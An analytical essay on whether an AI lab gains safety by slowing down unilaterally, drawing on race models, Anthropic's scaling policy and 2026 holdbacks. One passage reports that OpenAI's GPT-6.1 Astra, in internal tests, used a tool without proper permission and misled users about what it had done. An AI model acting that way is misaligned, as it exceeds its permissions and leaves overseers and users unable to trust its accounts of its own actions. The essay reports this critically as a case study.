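The most obvious benefit of slowing down is time to test a model, protect it from theft or prepare the people it might harm. Slowing down can also take pressure off competitors, but only if they know about it. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out without knowing that a competitor was holding back. A company that gives up revenue because of a danger also shows that it believes its own warnings, which may persuade governments and other labs more than further written warnings would.

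The most direct loss for a lab that slows down alone is revenue, which it needs to train its next model. It may also lose influence over standards, because it can no longer show that its safety practices work on the strongest models. If it was the most careful lab at the frontier, a less careful one takes its place.

These losses are not necessarily permanent. Anthropic held back its first chatbot and still took the technical lead in 2024, but it had kept training models the whole time, and a frontier model cost far less then than it does now.

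In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of restraint. A lab is "burning a lead" if it slows down while ahead and speeds up again before anyone overtakes it. It is "dropping out of the race" if it slows or stops even though it will fall behind. A lab that drops out can still do safety research for others to use, but the labs that stay in the race keep creating the danger that lab wanted to avoid.

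### An illustration with two labs

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which lab takes the lead. Suppose Lab A could build a system now, with a 10% risk that it causes a catastrophe. Each month of safety research before the system is built lowers that risk by one percentage point. Lab A publishes the research, so it helps whoever builds the system. Lab B is a few months behind and less careful, so the risk is somewhat higher if B builds the system instead.

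If A drops out, the risk is 10%, plus B's extra risk, minus one point for each month until B is ready.

| Months until B is ready | B's extra risk | Risk if A goes ahead now | Risk if A drops out | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 10% | 9% | Drop out |
| 2 | 5 points | 10% | 13% | Go ahead |
| 6 | 5 points | 10% | 9% | Drop out |
| 6 | 15 points | 10% | 19% | Go ahead |

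Burning the lead is better than either choice in every row. If A waits for almost two months and then builds the system itself, the risk is about 8%, and if it waits for almost six months, the risk is about 4%, however careless B is. But A has to know when B will be ready, and labs are bad at predicting this, as OpenAI's mistake about Claude showed. If A waits slightly too long, B builds the system first, just as if A had dropped out.

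The example also depends on each month of research lowering the risk by a full point. An early pause would achieve less if Christiano is right that most of the useful safety research can't be done until systems are close to dangerous. If each month lowered the risk by only a quarter of a point, a six-month delay would lower it by one and a half points, and dropping out would make things worse in every row.

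A lab also has to judge how careless its rival is, and its judgment is biased. If every lab thinks it is more careful than the others, each has a reason to stay ahead and none stops.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each of n teams trying to build the first powerful AI has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

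A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for the hostility between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters. If μ is low, a team gains a lot by cutting corners, and if it is high, the most skilled team will usually win anyway.

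Suppose first that teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. However, its own AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε if it wins, or ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

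s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. It also shows why adding teams is dangerous. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less on average by making its AI riskier. But cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

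| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | With 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Less hostility between teams also helps a great deal. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the level of hostility, e, lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

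There are exceptions. If skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When hostility and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The version in which everyone knows everything is the most relevant to a lab considering slowing down. In that version, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it the same value (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it has no reason to try to overtake.

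If the leader insists on a safety of 0.8 instead, the second team can win with a safety of just under 0.5. That is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get from the leader's success, so it overtakes the leader. The chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with 40% if the leader had been less cautious. In this model, a leader that is more cautious than its lead allows makes everybody less safe.

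The model leaves out much of what matters to a real lab. It has one race with one prize, whereas several companies now sell successful chatbots and the lead keeps changing. Its teams can't publish safety research that makes a rival's AI safer, persuade a government to intervene or show by their own restraint that they would accept a joint slowdown. They also all have the same attitude to risk. In the example above, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 61% if one of five teams drops out and everyone's capability is known. Dropping out looks good there only because the team that leaves is no more careful than those that stay.

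The result about information fits the events of 2022, when a rumour about Claude was enough to make OpenAI hurry, but it is a weaker argument for secrecy in general. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Their result also concerns what teams know about each other's capability, so a lab might want to keep its methods secret and still let outsiders check its precautions.

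### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic once promised to pause even if nobody else did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company committed to stop developing and releasing stronger models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with narrower conditions. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

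In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together. It said that if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

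The policy still contains promises to delay in some circumstances, although news reports described the change as the end of the pledge to pause. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which in the February version meant roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
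| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better precaution, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic promises to give up a lead but not to drop out of the race. In the second, its promise limits the damage from competition once everyone is already careful. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, where a promise to stop would hurt Anthropic most. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

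Anthropic softened this slightly in April, adding to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That sentence, which is still in the July version, allows the company to pause without obliging it to. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's position on a wider slowdown. They thought more time would probably be good if there were an effective way to slow AI development. But they wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the public deliberation that is missing. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree in advance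 on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

It would be hard to check whether every lab had slowed down. Favaro and Clark note that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have developed ways to verify arms treaties, but this took decades. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if a reliable verification system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

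This is a good argument against relying on one lab's pause to solve the problem. It is a weaker argument against ever pausing, because Favaro and Clark concede that a lone pause achieves something, only "much less". It also depends on the next front-runner being clearly more dangerous. That may be true of some competitors, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety teams and leaders who warn about the risks, and nobody has measured how much more careful Anthropic is than either.

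Anthropic also has a financial interest in the conclusion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before the June statement. A company in that position has good reason to say that everyone should slow down but that it can't go first.

### The case for going first

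Grace argues that people can stop a valuable technology despite economic pressure. She lists several that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her best example is human genetic modification. Hardly any country pursues it, although it might make a country more competitive and she knows of no explicit agreement between countries to refrain.

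People can coordinate without a treaty that binds every country. Grace thinks shared beliefs about danger can be enough, and so can the stigma of doing something most people condemn. A lab can contribute by telling the public about the risks, agreeing with other labs in advance on when to stop, or publishing less of the research that helps competitors. She compares publishing less to the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts around 1940 to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

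Her examples show that lasting restraint is possible, but not that one company can bring it about. Genetic modification of humans was already widely condemned, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. AI companies face no comparable disapproval, and their products earn them large sums every month. A pause by a leading lab might help create similar disapproval, but its competitors could carry on in the meantime.

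Carlsmith questions whether racing is better for each lab regardless of what the others do. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Amodei used for the first Claude. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter prefers to cooperate if the other will, but to hunt alone if the other won't.

He illustrates this with two countries that could build superintelligent AI, and invented odds of human extinction.

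| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Your country builds it first | 50% |
| The other country builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the other country is rushing, your country should rush too, because winning brings both a lower risk and a world it prefers. But if the other country is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. If your country gives extinction a value of zero, it would gain by rushing only if it valued a shared future at less than about 56% of a future it led. A 50% chance of leading would then be worth more to it than a 90% chance of sharing.

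In a stag hunt, both sides race if each expects the other to, even though both would have preferred to hold back. A credible first move toward restraint could therefore do more than gain a few months. But Carlsmith warns that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless and won't want a joint slowdown. He also thinks individual restraint is often too weak, and he is more hopeful about countries regulating their own companies.

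Some members of an online forum have applied this reasoning to Anthropic. In June 2026 one proposed that the company stop developing stronger models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders check that it had stopped and ask other labs to join. The member argued that Altman and Hassabis had suggested they would stop if others did, and that Chinese labs could not close much of the gap in three months. The member also thought that Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos models had already gotten governments' attention. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office had responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute.

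Critics replied that a lab can make this move only once, and that it would have more effect later, when more researchers at other companies were worried. One critic contrasted a pause over vague concerns with the restrictions on Mythos, for which Anthropic had named a specific danger that outsiders could understand. That seems right, because people can check whether a model finds software flaws. A company that stops because it feels unready gives competitors little reason to change their minds.

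Slowing down can be worthwhile even if the chance of persuading others to join is not high. In the second row of the earlier example, dropping out raises the risk from 10% to 13% if B carries on. Suppose that B might slow down too, and that a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 4%. A then lowers the expected risk by slowing down if the chance that B joins in is more than one in three.

A forum post from around April Fools' Day 2026 imagines such a pause, but it is fiction and can't help estimate this chance. Written as a news report, it describes Anthropic stopping training, AI-related companies losing more than $800 billion in market value and five countries quickly issuing a joint statement. Readers found the governments' reaction implausibly fast and positive, partly because the imaginary Anthropic publishes no evidence for its decision. One suggested that the company would first have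 to exhaust its own remedies, then let outside testers review the evidence and present it to the other labs.

### Holdbacks in 2026

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is the best recent example of a lab using a delay well. Until June, only selected partners outside Anthropic could use these models to find software flaws. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of its Glasswing project. The delay gave defenders a chance to repair these flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

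These are Anthropic's own figures, and finding a flaw does not fix it. The company reported that repairs had become the bottleneck, so some of the flaws were presumably still open when others caught up. By October a Chinese model had nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Some critics also objected that Anthropic had called the models too dangerous for the public but given them to large companies that might become its customers. Still, the holdback let people outside the lab protect themselves in the meantime, which delaying a chatbot by a few months in 2022 did not.

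OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra gained less. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. It cancelled the release after internal tests, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The Hungarian news site Origo adds in *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) that the model had tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

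These faults make the model a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than refusing to sell a model that worked well. The decision also did little to slow progress at the frontier. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and according to Origo, the company may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra to train later models.

OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its strongest models to work on safety. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage but gave no figure.

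Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's later proposals. Google must have been working on at least some of these models before OpenAI's decision, so the releases don't show that it sped up to take advantage of it. Still, OpenAI's restraint did not persuade Google to wait.

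Anthropic did slow down, though not necessarily in response to OpenAI. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that the company now required better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

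UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. The company has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. To make sensitive models harder to steal, it now trains them on isolated computers. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei says they will make up for some of the delay but far from all of it. If the work is not good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

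This goes further than the holdbacks before 2023, when labs withheld products but kept training. It also goes further than Anthropic's policy requires. The policy would have obliged the company to delay if it had a clear lead, but Amodei's own description of the race makes such a lead unlikely. For six weeks, he did part of what Favaro and Clark had said would accomplish little.

Competitors responded mostly with statements. Within hours, Altman and Brockman published one proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which labs would raise as safety methods improved. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails. By early December, no other lab was known to have announced a matching delay. But OpenAI had paused in September and Anthropic in November, so two leading labs had each given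 up some time within three months.

Siegler (2026) had noticed something similar in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* He compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. But he pointed out that the labs had no formal agreement to stop one from overtaking the others. He saw more potential in two proposals for outside checks: a White House plan to vet models before release and a standards body suggested by Hassabis.

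A private agreement between labs might be illegal. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same report, explains that competition authorities could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. This makes separate, public decisions to slow down more valuable, since each lab can make one without a deal. It also gives labs that want to slow down a reason to ask for a law, as Amodei did in his essay. He proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days.

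Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. In the fictional report there was a crash instead, but the rise is poor evidence that pauses cost little, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index. Investors were also reacting to a six-week delay, while the fictional pause had no end date.

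Slowing down may even help the labs financially. Reed Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, argues that investors can see a path to profit more easily if the race slows, because each stronger model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, restraint costs the labs less than it seems to, but it is also a weaker signal, because people who suspect that a lab is saving money, or seeking rules that keep out smaller rivals, will not take its pause as proof of danger. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the call to slow down, but he also has a financial interest, since his company sells the chips.

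### When slowing alone buys the most time

A lab that slows down alone can delay chatbots only by as much as its lead over competitors that are both able and willing to release one. In 2020 and 2021, Google could keep its chatbot private for a long time because most other firms with comparable models were also reluctant to release them. A lab has much less time if even one capable competitor is determined to launch. It can extend that time somewhat by publishing less about its methods.

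Whether a lab should delay release or training depends on the danger. Withholding a finished model helps if the main worry is what users might do with it, as with Mythos. It does little about dangers that arise inside the lab or from increasingly capable models, because training continues. To address those, a lab has to delay training, as Anthropic did in November, which is a bigger sacrifice and harder for outsiders to verify.

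Extra time is more useful when there is a definite task to finish. The partners who had Mythos knew what to do with it, and each repair made later attacks less dangerous, whoever built the next such model. Anthropic's plan to improve its security before January is also fairly concrete. Improving alignment is more open-ended, so a lab that pauses to work on it should decide beforehand what result would let it resume. Otherwise it may resume just because a competitor is getting close.

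A lab that hopes others will follow has to choose carefully what to reveal. Evidence of a danger can give competitors a reason to stop, and a believable promise not to launch before a certain date can remove a reason to hurry. If competitors learn only that the lab has a powerful model, they may speed up, as they did in November 2022. They are also more likely to follow if they already want to slow down but are afraid to do so alone. That was more plausible in late 2026, after Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei, than before ChatGPT.

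All of this applies mainly to a lab in the lead. A lab in second place that stops alone delays nothing, unless its pause persuades the leader to wait or the leader had been rushing to stay ahead of it.
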